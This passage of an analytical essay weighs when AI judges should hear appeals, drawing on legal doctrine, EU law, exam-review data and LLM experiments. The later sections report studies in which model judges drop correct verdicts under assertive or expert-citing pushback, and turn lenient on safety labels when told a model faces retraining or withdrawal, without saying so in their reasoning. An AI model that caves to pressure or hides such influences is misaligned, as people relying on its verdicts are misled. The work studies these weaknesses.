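His proposed remedy is to offer them a cheaper first look, in which the court decides only whether the case deserves a full appeal. In his example, a full appeal costs $100,000, a first look costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. After the first look, the court knows that the chance of reversal is either 90% or 10%. For an appellant whose chance is 15% to begin with, a full appeal would bring an expected benefit of $37,500, far less than its cost. A first look would find a promising case one time in sixteen, with a gain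 of $125,000 each time after the cost of the full appeal. That averages about $7,800, which is also too little, so this appellant should give up. At 25%, a first look is worth about $23,400, slightly more than it costs. On these numbers, the first look is the best choice for chances between about 23% and 69%, and above that the appellant should go straight to a full appeal.

Only the appellant knows an appeal's starting chance of success, so Shavell would let appellants choose between a full appeal and a request for one. He found no legal system that offers this choice. Courts give appellants either a right to a full appeal, which is usual at the first level of appeal, or only a right to ask for one, as at the US Supreme Court.

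Sports leagues use a different kind of price, which needs no money and so could also apply to a model. Under the traditional challenge system in tennis, a player may make three incorrect challenges to line calls per set, and a correct challenge uses up nothing. In the National Football League, a coach who challenges a ruling and loses also loses a timeout. A player who thinks that a call was wrong with probability p stands to gain G, the value of having the call reversed, and risks V, the value of keeping a challenge in hand. It pays to challenge only if pG > (1 − p)V, or

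p > V/(G + V).

If overturning a call is worth as much as keeping a challenge (V), the player should challenge only calls that are more likely wrong than right. V falls near the end of a set, so it then makes sense to challenge on a hunch.

In sport, cameras settle line calls almost perfectly, so a bad challenge wastes time but rarely produces a wrong call. Most judges are more fallible, so limiting challenges also protects their accuracy. A limit works only if the judge can recognise a returning party, because a party that can open new accounts can make unlimited challenges.

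Appeals may also improve the original decisions. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that adjudicators who foresee which decisions would provoke an appeal will avoid making them, which means much of the benefit comes without anyone appealing. An AI judge does not respond to the threat of appeal by default. To get the same effect, its developers would have to use reversals to retrain it or to choose between judges.

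### Grounds for reopening a verdict

Legal systems also restrict what an appeal may contain. The closest parallel to asking an AI judge to reconsider is probably Rule 59(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a party ask the same court to change a judgment it has just issued. The US Supreme Court described the rule's limits in *Banister v. Davis* (2020). The party has 28 days to file and cannot get an extension. The court that issued the judgment will not consider arguments or evidence the party could have raised before the decision. It may consider a change in the controlling law or previously unavailable evidence, though these rarely arise within 28 days.

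Gregory Banister, a Texas prisoner, asked a federal court to overturn his conviction, arguing mainly that his lawyers had done poor work. The court refused, and he filed a Rule 59(e) motion alleging clear errors of law and fact in the decision. Five days later, without asking the state to respond, the judge issued a single paragraph saying that he had reviewed the materials and stood by the decision. A review under this rule can be very short because the judge needs to check only the errors the party names.

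The party's main difficulty is telling an error from a disagreement. The court in *Payton v. Davis* repeated an earlier court's warning that what looks like a clear error may be "simply a point of disagreement between the Court and the litigant".

Rule 60(b) covers judgments that are already final. Williams and Hurney's *Kemp v. United States* (2022), a law firm's commentary, summarises the grounds for relief, which include mistake, excusable neglect, newly discovered evidence, fraud, a void judgment and any other reason that justifies relief. A party relying on any of the first four must file within a year. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in the case itself, *Kemp v. United States* (2022), settled that "mistake" includes a judge's own errors of law.

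When a party wants to add evidence on appeal, English courts apply a test from *Ladd v Marshall*, a 1954 Court of Appeal case. The party must show that it could not have obtained the evidence for the trial with reasonable diligence, that the evidence would probably have an important influence on the result, and that it appears credible. In *Ladd*, a witness who had testified that she did not remember a disputed payment later offered to say she had seen it. The court refused a new trial because a witness who now admitted to lying was hardly credible. The credibility condition matters for appeals to an AI judge because new evidence that would be decisive if true may still not justify reopening a case.

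Appeal courts also defer to the first judge more on some questions than on others. US federal appeal courts decide questions of law afresh, but overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly erroneous, and discretionary decisions only for an abuse of discretion. English courts will also intervene if the procedure was unfair, even when nobody has shown that the result was wrong. *Process Costs and Error Costs* (De Saulles, 2017) lists correcting unfair procedure as one of the two purposes of civil appeals, alongside correcting wrong decisions.

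Deferring to the first judge makes sense when the second is no better placed to decide. Appeal judges, for example, read a transcript, while the trial judge saw the witnesses. An AI judge that rereads the same essay with the same instructions has no advantage over its first reading, so a different opinion is a poor reason to change the mark.

According to *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), published by the exams regulator Ofqual, exam boards in England change a mark when a review shows that a marking or administrative error made it incorrect. If the original mark was a reasonable application of the mark scheme, it stands, even if the reviewer would have given a different one. Without this rule, a review would be a regrade, and a student could gain from the differences between graders described earlier.

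These systems all require the party to identify a particular error or bring evidence it could not have brought before. They give repetition no weight, which fits its likelihood ratio of about 1.

The ban on evidence that the party could have offered earlier is harder to justify on grounds of accuracy, since a proof is no less valid because a student forgot to attach it. Courts exclude late evidence mainly to make parties present their whole case at the start and to let disputes end. Both reasons apply to some extent to an AI judge, though a rehearing takes it little effort. A party that can hold material back can also try one version of its case, watch the response and return with another. Federal law on prisoners' petitions allows some later claims but restricts them. As *Banister* describes, a prisoner always gets one federal challenge to his conviction. To bring a second, he needs permission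 from a higher court and may not repeat an old claim. A new claim must rest on a new and retroactive constitutional rule, or on facts that he could not have discovered earlier and that would establish his innocence.

### What European law requires

European Union law gives some people the right to challenge a machine's decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If an organisation makes such a decision because a contract requires it or because the person consented, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the conditions for making these decisions, but not this list of rights.

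In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for an organisation to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign off on the machine's output. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. The same reasoning could cover an AI judge whose marks a busy official always accepts. In 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure used their data. The regulation still does not define what counts as a good reason to reverse a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) quotes a description of the right to contest as "barely articulated".

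Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision such as removing a post or suspending an account. If a complaint contains sufficient grounds to think the decision was unfounded, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. So the AI-judged moderation appeals that the researchers at Meta imagined would need human supervision in the EU. A language model can still do much of the reviewer's work. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes models that summarise long evidence for the human reviewer and draft explanations of the decision under the platform's policy.

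Under Article 21, a user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body cannot impose its decision on the platform, and it charges users little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the user loses, he or she does not have to pay the platform's costs unless he or she manifestly acted in bad faith. In Shavell's terms, a user with a weak case therefore pays almost nothing to bring it, though it still takes time.

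Article 23 deters unfounded complaints through suspension rather than a fee. After a warning, platforms must suspend, for a reasonable period, the handling of complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. They must consider the number of unfounded complaints, their share of all the person's complaints, how serious the misuse is and, where they can identify them, the person's intentions. A single weak complaint therefore carries no penalty. This suits AI parties better than a fee, since it penalises the habit of appealing everything. Like the limits in sport, however, it depends on knowing who is complaining.

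### What evidence is enough to revoke an automated decision

Freiesleben and colleagues try to supply the standard that the law leaves out. They distinguish contesting a decision from what computer scientists call recourse, which means telling a rejected loan applicant what to change, such as paying off a debt, on the assumption that the decision was right. Contesting a decision means questioning whether it was right, which they judge by the decision maker's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it has reason to reverse a rejection if the applicant can show that she would repay.

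Explanations of a model's behaviour provide weaker evidence for an appeal than many researchers expected. Suppose an explanation shows that a loan applicant would have been more likely to get the loan if she had asked for more money. This conflicts with her intuition that asking for more should not improve her chances. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her intuition is correct, the conflict establishes only that the model errs somewhere among cases similar to hers. Most models do, and the decision about her may still be right.

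They argue that three kinds of evidence make a stronger case. The simplest is a wrong fact in the record, such as an outdated salary, when correcting it would change the decision. Another is relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as handwritten notes and a version history from a student accused of having an AI write her essay. The third, which they call predictive multiplicity, is that other models just as likely to be right give different answers about the same person.

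Multiplicity is useful with AI judges because several of them can easily assess the same work. Suppose that 100 models are equally well supported, and that 70 reject an applicant while 30 accept her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This minimum can never exceed 50%, so disagreement alone cannot prove that a decision is more likely wrong than right. It seems a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it. Freiesleben and colleagues also want the comparison models drawn at random and without regard to the applicant's details. Otherwise a party could report only the models that favour it.

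Freiesleben and colleagues base their case for admitting neglected evidence on a theorem that extra information does not increase an ideal decision maker's errors on average. The theorem assumes that the decision maker sees the extra information whatever it turns out to be. A party who shows her notes only when they help her is selecting the evidence, and the judge has to allow for that, as in the disclosure models. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They assume that the applicant and the bank both want the right answer, and they leave open who should provide the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict.

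In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) start from the conflict between a person who believes a decision was an error and an institution that may prefer that nobody finds out. They define contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. Their definition uses a triggering standard, which requires the information to show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. They distinguish this from an overturn standard, which requires enough information to reverse the decision.

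This distinction solves much of the problem with multiplicity, which can easily meet the triggering standard but fail the other. It also suits an AI judge, because letting a party use fairly weak evidence to trigger a fresh check takes some computing time but need not cause false reversals, as long as the check relies on something better than the party's argument.

In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The pattern behind the prediction is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, his diagnosis gives him a reason to think he is in the other 5%, and he doesn't need to show that the model is bad. A patient who says only that models make mistakes has given no reason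 to think the model is wrong about him.

Finding such a reason takes expertise that many people lack. Huang and Grote propose letting people ask a model a limited number of questions of the form "what would you have decided if this fact were different?", with a case worker to help them choose. They limit the number because unrestricted questions could expose private data or let someone reconstruct the model. They also worry that people who understand the model well will adjust their applications to suit it. This is perhaps the strongest reason for a limit when the party being judged will try whatever works, because questions that help a wronged person find an error can also help that party find a weakness in the judge.

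Hearing appeals can also be justified on grounds other than accuracy. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that a system can work well and still lack legitimacy, meaning that the people subject to it do not accept its power over them as rightful. He cites research in which people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority explains itself and gives them a voice. He therefore wants a guaranteed second look, with accessible challenges, impartial review and effective remedies. On this view, an institution might reasonably hear appeals even where the break-even formula weighs against it. But the argument rests on people's consent to being governed, so it provides no similar reason to hear a model that objects to its training score. A right to be heard also does not imply a right to win more often, so an institution can grant people a hearing with little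 loss of accuracy if it keeps the false reversal rate low.

### What overturn rates measure

Records of exam reviews are unusually complete. For the summer 2025 exams in England, Ofqual counted 243,150 challenges to grades in GCSEs, which most pupils take at 16. Exam boards changed 58,725 of those grades, or 24.2%. For AS and A levels, which pupils usually take at 17 and 18, boards changed 14,150 of 58,830 challenged grades, or 24.1%. About a quarter of US court appeals also succeed, if Shavell's estimate is right.

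The overturn rate depends on both how many challenged verdicts were wrong and how well the reviewer could tell. In the notation used earlier, it equals (1 − a)t + af, where a is the share of challenged verdicts that were correct, t the true reversal rate and f the false reversal rate. Very different systems can produce the same 24%, so that figure does not mean that a quarter of exam grades are wrong.

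| True reversal rate | False reversal rate | Share of challenged verdicts that were wrong | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 24% | 24% |
| 60% | 15% | 20% | 24% |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 24% |
| 24% | 24% | Any | 24% |

In the second row, half of the reversals are mistakes. In the third, every reversal is right, but most of the original errors go uncorrected. In the last, the reviewer reverses decisions at random. England's rule that a reversal requires a marking error should keep the false reversal rate low, but the published figures don't show whether it does.

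Even with perfect reviewers, the figures would describe only the grades that someone challenged. Schools challenged 4.3% of GCSE grades, and the boards changed 1.0% of all grades awarded. The true error rate was about 1% if every unchallenged grade was right, and about 24% if unchallenged grades were wrong as often as challenged ones. Sherwood (2025), in *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors*, thinks the data on changed marks give a clearer picture of marking accuracy, but they do so only for the papers that schools sent back, which schools do not choose at random.

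The number of grades changed on review can depend heavily on who asks for one. Qualifications Wales' *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* reports that schools in Wales challenged 1.4% of 312,880 GCSE grades in summer 2025, and that 0.3% of all grades changed. Roughly 21% of challenges therefore succeeded, which is not far from England's rate, but the share of all grades that changed was about a third of England's. We can't tell from the overturn rates whether Welsh marking was better or Welsh schools left more errors unchallenged.

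What people stand to gain also affects which verdicts they challenge. The GCSE grade that schools challenged most often was a 3, one below the grade 4 that students often need for further study or work. This illustrates Shavell's condition, since a larger gain makes even a weak appeal worth bringing. The same incentive may help explain some of the large differences in overturn rates between exam papers. Reviewers changed the mark in 17% of 42,700 reviews of one English language paper, but in 76% of 235 reviews of an economics paper. The economics paper may also have been harder to mark consistently, and the overturn rates alone cannot separate the two explanations.

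Appeals also uncover far more decisions that were too harsh than too lenient. When reviewers changed the mark on a GCSE paper, they lowered it 30% of the time, in about 45,800 cases, so the original markers were evidently too generous quite often. Yet only about 230 GCSE grades went down, while 58,500 went up. This is probably because schools mostly request reviews for students just below a grade boundary, where gaining a few marks raises the grade but losing a few doesn't lower it. Students who received a higher grade than they deserved had no reason to ask for a review. An AI judge that learned only from successful appeals would get many corrections for harshness and almost none for leniency, so it would probably become too generous over time.

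The same cautions apply to platforms. The Digital Services Act requires them to report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, and it requires outside dispute bodies to report their outcomes. The reversal rate at an outside body depends partly on which cases reach it, so a high rate need not mean that the platform moderates badly. A platform that corrects its obvious mistakes at the complaint stage leaves mostly difficult cases for the outside body, while one that ignores complaints leaves the easy ones too. If a body also finds for the user whenever a platform fails to respond, its reversal rate partly measures how often platforms fail to respond.

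To measure how accurate its decisions are, an institution would have to re-examine a random sample of all of them, including those nobody challenged, using a more reliable method than the original. Exam boards, for example, could have senior examiners re-mark unchallenged scripts. To measure how often appeals overturn wrong verdicts and how often they overturn right ones, the institution would also need appeals against verdicts it already knew to be right or wrong. Courts can hardly stage such appeals, but anyone with a set of questions and an answer key can stage thousands of them with an AI judge.

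## Experiments that give a judge the same argument in different settings

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) staged challenges of this kind with eight language models to find out why models give in so readily to users in conversation yet seem to do well as judges. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from five collections, covering common sense, logic, medicine and various academic subjects, and explained its reasoning. The researchers then paired each answer with a different one from another model. They chose about 3,600 pairs so that the original answer was right in about half of them and the rival answer was right in the rest.

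In the follow-up setting, the model received the rival answer and its reasoning as the user's next message. In the side-by-side setting, the model saw the question and both answers in a new conversation, with no sign of which answer was its own, and chose between them. The table shows how often each model switched to the rival answer.

| Model | Correct answers abandoned, follow-up | Correct answers abandoned, side by side | Wrong answers abandoned, follow-up | Wrong answers abandoned, side by side |
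|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |
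| Average | 45.2% | 31.1% | 66.4% | 55.7% |

Seven of the eight models gave way more often in conversation, though for DeepSeek-V3 the difference could be chance. GPT-4o mini gave way more often in the side-by-side setting. On average, the side-by-side setting cut the false reversal rate by almost a third but the true reversal rate by only a sixth.

The two settings also differed in their instructions. In the side-by-side setting, the model was told to analyse both arguments before choosing, while in the follow-up setting it was told to reply with only the letter of its answer. Some of the side-by-side advantage may therefore come from analysing the arguments first, and a judge that analysed each appeal before replying might get part of that advantage within the conversation.

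### Reasoning and style

Kim and Khashabi also varied the follow-up message. Three versions were formal and asked the model to assess the rival answer. The version with the full reasoning persuaded the models in 56.1% of cases, the version with half the reasoning cut out in 43.3%, and the version with only the answer in 24.1%.

The other three versions imitated the way people usually talk to chatbots. A short remark on the first point where the two arguments diverged succeeded in 48.6% of cases. A message that questioned the model's certainty and proposed the rival answer succeeded in 53.8%. A flat assertion of the rival answer, with no reasons, succeeded in 84.5%.

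So the same unsupported answer was more than three times as persuasive when the user simply asserted it. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to the casual, assertive style. But the formal message also included an instruction to take the model's own earlier analysis into account, which the casual one lacked, and this may explain some of the gap. If so, people running an AI judge might be able to reduce the effect by adding a similar instruction to each appeal, even though they can't control a party's tone.

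Longer arguments are not always more persuasive. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) challenged seven models with arguments for wrong answers that ran from one sentence to ten. On average, the models abandoned between 47% and 50% of their correct answers at every length. Two of the smaller Qwen models abandoned correct answers about ten percentage points more often when the argument had ten sentences instead of one, while the steadiest models did so slightly less often, perhaps by chance. These results are compatible with Kim and Khashabi's earlier result, although Nikeghbal and colleagues contrast the two. Kim and Khashabi's biggest increase came between no reasoning and half of it, and a single sentence of argument may have most of the persuasive effect.

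*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 21 ways of phrasing a user's opinion on about 42,000 factual questions, with 14 open models. The models' answers depended on how confident the user sounded and whom the user credited with the opinion. The user's own claims to expertise and pressure on the model to answer correctly made almost no difference. Accuracy fell most, by 29 percentage points to 28%, when the user presented a wrong opinion as one that user and model shared. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this phrasing may have changed the question, because it also asked for the joint answer of user and model. The model always saw the opinion before answering, so these tests measure how phrasing biases a first verdict, not how it overturns one.

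Tone can also matter when a party describes its own conduct, and a judge of conduct will often hear from people who are defending themselves. *BayesBench* (2026) used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models read the same facts told neutrally, with self-blame or defensively. A separate judge found that 72% of the models' supportive responses were unwarranted by the evidence when the teller was defensive, compared with 60% when the teller was neutral and 56% when the teller was self-blaming.

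### How well the models told good challenges from bad ones

The models Kim and Khashabi tested often changed their answers, but all eight abandoned wrong answers more often than correct ones in all seven conditions. The gap was sometimes tiny. Faced with a flat assertion, Llama-3.3-70B abandoned 97.8% of its wrong answers and 97.5% of its correct ones.

Some of this discrimination did not depend on the rival's argument. When the models assessed only the rival's answer, without its reasoning, they switched about twice as often if their own answer was wrong (31.7% against 16.4%), presumably because they had been less sure of those answers. Adding the full reasoning roughly doubled how often they gave up wrong answers but nearly tripled how often they gave up right ones. The models did respond to the quality of arguments to some extent. Kim and Khashabi had another model score the arguments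 on both sides of 319 disagreements, giving each a mark out of 25. The rival's argument scored 0.9 points higher on average when the challenge succeeded, and the original scored 2.6 points higher when it failed.

Kim and Khashabi measure the benefit of a challenge as the true reversal rate minus the false reversal rate. The difference was 24.6 percentage points in the side-by-side setting, 21.1 for a follow-up with full reasoning and 17.1 for the flat assertion. Half the answers were right to begin with, so accuracy rose by about half as much.

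They do not calculate break-even accuracy, but it can be calculated from their averages by dividing the true reversal rate by the sum of the two rates. The last two columns below apply those averages to 100 challenged answers.

| Setting | True reversal rate | False reversal rate | Break-even accuracy | Right afterwards if 50 were right | Right afterwards if 80 were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
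| Side by side | 55.7% | 31.1% | 64% | 62 | 66 |
| Follow-up, full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 59% | 61 | 57 |
| Follow-up, bare answer for assessment | 31.7% | 16.4% | 66% | 58 | 73 |
| Follow-up, flat assertion | 92.9% | 75.7% | 55% | 59 | 38 |

Every setting improves accuracy when half the answers are right and lowers it when 80% are. The bare answer produces the smallest gain in the first case and the smallest loss in the second, because a judge that is usually right benefits more from being hard to persuade. GPT-4.1 did better than average, with a break-even accuracy of 75% side by side and 68% in the follow-up, but both figures are still below 80%.

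These figures probably make hearing appeals look better than it would be in practice. When a model was wrong, the challenger always supplied the right answer, whereas a real party might argue for a different wrong one. The bad arguments were also honest mistakes by other models, and nobody had selected them for persuasiveness. When Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the wrong argument that had moved the most models on each question, the share of correct answers abandoned by one Qwen model rose from 46% to 69%. Real parties can also keep arguing, and in three small models a wrong opinion changed more answers over several rounds than in one, according to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026).

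The last column may be too pessimistic because Kim and Khashabi used only questions on which models disagreed. A judge might hold more firmly to its verdicts on easier questions.

It's also unclear how far multiple-choice results carry over to essays or conduct. The models were best at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, where they abandoned 58.8% of wrong answers and 31.4% of correct ones across the six kinds of follow-up. On common-sense questions the figures were 66.8% and 56.8%. Legitimate appeals may be harder to tell from manipulation when the right answer depends more on judgement than on knowledge or calculation.

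### Who seems to be speaking

Showing the model two answers side by side removes the user from the conversation and hides which answer was the model's own. Later experiments vary these two factors separately.

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six small open models answer a question and then showed them six lines asserting the same wrong answer. The models dropped 66.5% of their correct answers when the lines had no stated source, 57.4% when the lines were attributed to numbered people, and 79.4% when they were attributed to a panel of experts. A plain request to double-check made the models drop only 10.3%. Most of what looks like deference to a speaker may be a response to the repeated answer itself, in which case removing the party's name from an appeal would do little to prevent it.

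These models also did not usefully distinguish right answers from wrong ones in the unattributed lines. They corrected 63.1% of their errors when the lines gave the right answer, but they gave up a slightly larger share of their correct answers when the lines gave a wrong one. At these rates, break-even accuracy is just under 50%.

Models also seem to be less critical of reasoning they take to be their own. Nikeghbal and colleagues sometimes told a model that the argument against its answer came from its own earlier work on the same question. All seven models then gave in more often, by 7 points on average and by 19 in one case. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check it. In some trials they instead presented the same claim as coming from an outside source, such as a user or a tool. In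 ten of twelve tests, the best outside label produced a statistically significant increase, of 23 to 93 points, in how often models explicitly rejected the claim. Each test had only 30 items. Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so relabelling exposed mistakes more than it improved answers.

A judge may therefore examine its verdict more critically if it appears to be someone else's. This supports Kim and Khashabi's advice to present a disagreement as an evaluation task in a new session. But the judge may need to see more than the appeal. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) gave models advice that contradicted their first answer. The models changed up to 85% of their answers when the first answer was hidden, and were more confident in the first answer when they could see it. The side-by-side setting partly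 avoids both problems because it shows the original argument without marking it as the judge's own.

### Newer models

More capable models have since replaced the ones Kim and Khashabi tested. The later studies described here show how recent models respond to challenges in conversation, but they do not repeat the side-by-side comparison. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 abandoned 23% of its correct answers when given an argument for a wrong one. Qwen3.5-35B had the lowest rate, at 17.5%, while an older Llama model with 8 billion parameters abandoned 97%. The rate also depended on the subject, though much less than on the model. Averaged over all seven models, it was 21% in elementary mathematics and 81% in moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so their results give a false reversal rate but no true reversal rate.

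*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It replayed each conversation with and without one line of pushback, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On 240 short moral cases, the models that changed their verdicts most after an opposing opinion differed from those that changed most after a mild challenge that named no alternative. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control after an opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts after either. A test that uses only one kind of pushback could therefore rank candidate judges in the wrong order.

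The opposing opinion's effect was also about 40 points larger when a model's repeated answers to a case were split than when they all agreed. This is some reason to trust reversals, since a split suggests that the original verdict was doubtful. But it also means that a judge is easiest to sway on close cases, where a party has the most reason to appeal.

Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a model that changed its answer was correcting a mistake or just giving in. After an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more readily than correct ones, by 51 points. It did this by redoing the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of its replies without pushback and in at least 70% under most of the politely worded challenges. Haiku 4.5 usually gave way without recalculating, and it abandoned correct answers more readily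 than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. The weak discrimination in Kim and Khashabi's results is therefore not a fixed property of language models. A challenge that prompts a model to check its work can be useful even if it contains no evidence, because the model produces the evidence itself.

Written working can also make a model less likely to give up a wrong answer. Huang and Zhang planted a derivation with one corrupted step in Sonnet 4.6's original answer. When challenges named no alternative, the model gave up the wrong answer 29 to 41 percentage points less often than when the original answer contained only the wrong result. It still corrected the faulty derivation in many cases, and it abandoned a sound one in only about 5%. The effect did not appear reliably with other problems or with Haiku 4.5, so it may be specific to this set-up.

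### Telling the judge what its verdict will do

A party can also argue from the consequences of the verdict instead of the merits of its case. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,520 fixed responses, ranging from harmless to plainly dangerous. Three AI judges from the Qwen and DeepSeek families labelled each response safe or unsafe, first with no added message and then with a message about the model under evaluation. One message said that low scores would lead to the model's retraining, another that they would lead to its permanent withdrawal, and a third that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

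The judges mostly became more lenient, especially towards borderline responses. In the largest change, a version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of one set of borderline responses unsafe when it saw no message, and 23.3% when the message promised wide release. Gupta and colleagues had expected that promise to make judges stricter, because releasing a dangerous model to millions of people would do more harm. The result counts against the idea that the judges were trying to protect the other model from a bad outcome.

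The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points across two safety benchmarks, but averaging their detailed results gives only 0.3 to 2.6 points. On WildGuard, one of the benchmarks, the promise of release made DeepSeek-R1 slightly stricter in all four categories of response. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but about ten of those showed no change. The experiment also had no control message of similar length without the consequences, so any extra text stressing the evaluation's importance might have had the same effect.

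Leniency also corrected some errors. On the HarmBench benchmark, the retraining message lowered the share of borderline responses that Qwen labelled unsafe from 38.7% to 32.7%, and the share of harmless responses it wrongly labelled unsafe from 10% to 7.3%. The message seems to have raised Qwen's general threshold for labelling a response unsafe without helping it tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

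A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences. If that result is right, an auditor who read the reasoning would have missed the bias. But the search may have been faulty, because its terms included "consequence" and "production", and it is surprising that neither word appeared in thousands of discussions of harmful text.

Other studies also suggest that talk of stakes has less effect than a direct challenge. In a study by Seo and colleagues, statements about how much the answer mattered to the user changed accuracy by at most four points. In *Judge AI* (2026), models decided whether to uphold the criminal conviction of a defendant who was either sympathetic or not. Several of the newer models responded to sympathy, unlike the model in the original experiment, but legal precedent had a much stronger effect in all but one configuration.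 One version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic.

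## Experiments that push back after the verdict

Most of the models in the last section defended their own answers, but a judge hearing an appeal has given a verdict on someone else's work. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested this situation with 100 prompts from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two collections for comparing chatbots. Each prompt came with two chatbots' responses. Two judges, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, picked the better response in each pair and stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Dutta and Moharir then reopened the 200 verdicts in several ways without changing the responses.

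When the judges received the original request again, 2 of the 200 verdicts changed. A neutral invitation to reconsider changed none. Dutta and Moharir then sent challenges that favoured whichever response the judge had rejected. Some challenges only expressed doubt, some gave reasons, and some reported that outside experts disagreed. The three kinds changed 49% of verdicts on average, and the appeal to experts changed 74%.

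Both models ran at a setting that removes most of the randomness from their replies, so they were likely to repeat even a doubtful verdict. A developer who checked them only by repeating each request would have thought them almost perfectly reliable judges.

### What the judges were responding to

Because these challenges always favoured the rejected response, the 49% figure could reflect judges following the challenger's recommendation or backing away from any verdict that someone questioned. Dutta and Moharir ran a control to separate the two explanations. They chose which response each message favoured without regard to the verdict, so about half of the messages supported the judge's verdict. In this control, 19.4% of verdicts changed, and 31.7% changed when the message cited experts.

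The judges did not move towards the response that the message favoured. Their verdicts matched it in 51.3% of cases after a neutral request and 49.4% after a challenge. Given that neutral requests changed no verdicts, these figures imply that the judges abandoned about 18% of the verdicts that a message opposed and about 21% of those it supported. They seem to have treated almost any challenge as a sign of error and switched to the only other option. Some messages may also have confused them, since a message could report that experts disagreed and then favour the judge's own choice.

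Messages that opposed the verdict succeeded 49% of the time in the main experiment but only about 18% in the control, so the 49% figure looks less reliable. The way the favoured response was chosen can't explain this gap, because both figures cover only messages against the verdict. The two runs probably differed in some other way, such as wording.

*Not One Belief* (2026) found nearly the opposite with short factual questions. It separated the user's disagreement from the rival answer the user named, and the named answer accounted for almost all of the effect. The two results are compatible. A factual question can have thousands of possible answers, so disagreement alone doesn't point a model to any particular one, whereas a judge choosing between two responses has only one alternative. A pass-or-fail judge also has only one alternative, so forbidding parties to name the verdict they want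 would probably do little to protect it.

### What the reversals did to accuracy

People had already compared the responses in 86 of the 100 pairs, and Dutta and Moharir counted a verdict as right if it matched the human preference. By this standard, 68% of the verdicts in the main experiment were right before any challenge. The challenges overturned 54% of the wrong verdicts and 45% of the right ones.

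The challenges reversed 45% of correct verdicts and 54% of wrong ones. At those rates, challenges raise accuracy only if it starts below 0.54/(0.54 + 0.45), or about 55%, and here it started at 68%. For every 100 verdicts, the challenges made 30.6 correct verdicts wrong and corrected 17.3 wrong ones, so accuracy fell to about 55%. Of the 47.9 reversals, 64% were harmful, which is the share that Dutta and Moharir report.

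Despite that share, the judges did slightly better than chance at choosing which verdicts to reverse. A judge that reversed at random would have done harm in 68% of its reversals, because 68% of its verdicts were right to begin with. These judges were 1.2 times as likely to give up a wrong verdict as a right one, but that ratio had to exceed 2.1 for challenges to make them more accurate overall. Even the small advantage could be chance, since it rests on a gap of nine points on 86 pairs. Some of the "wrong" verdicts may also have been reasonable differences of taste.

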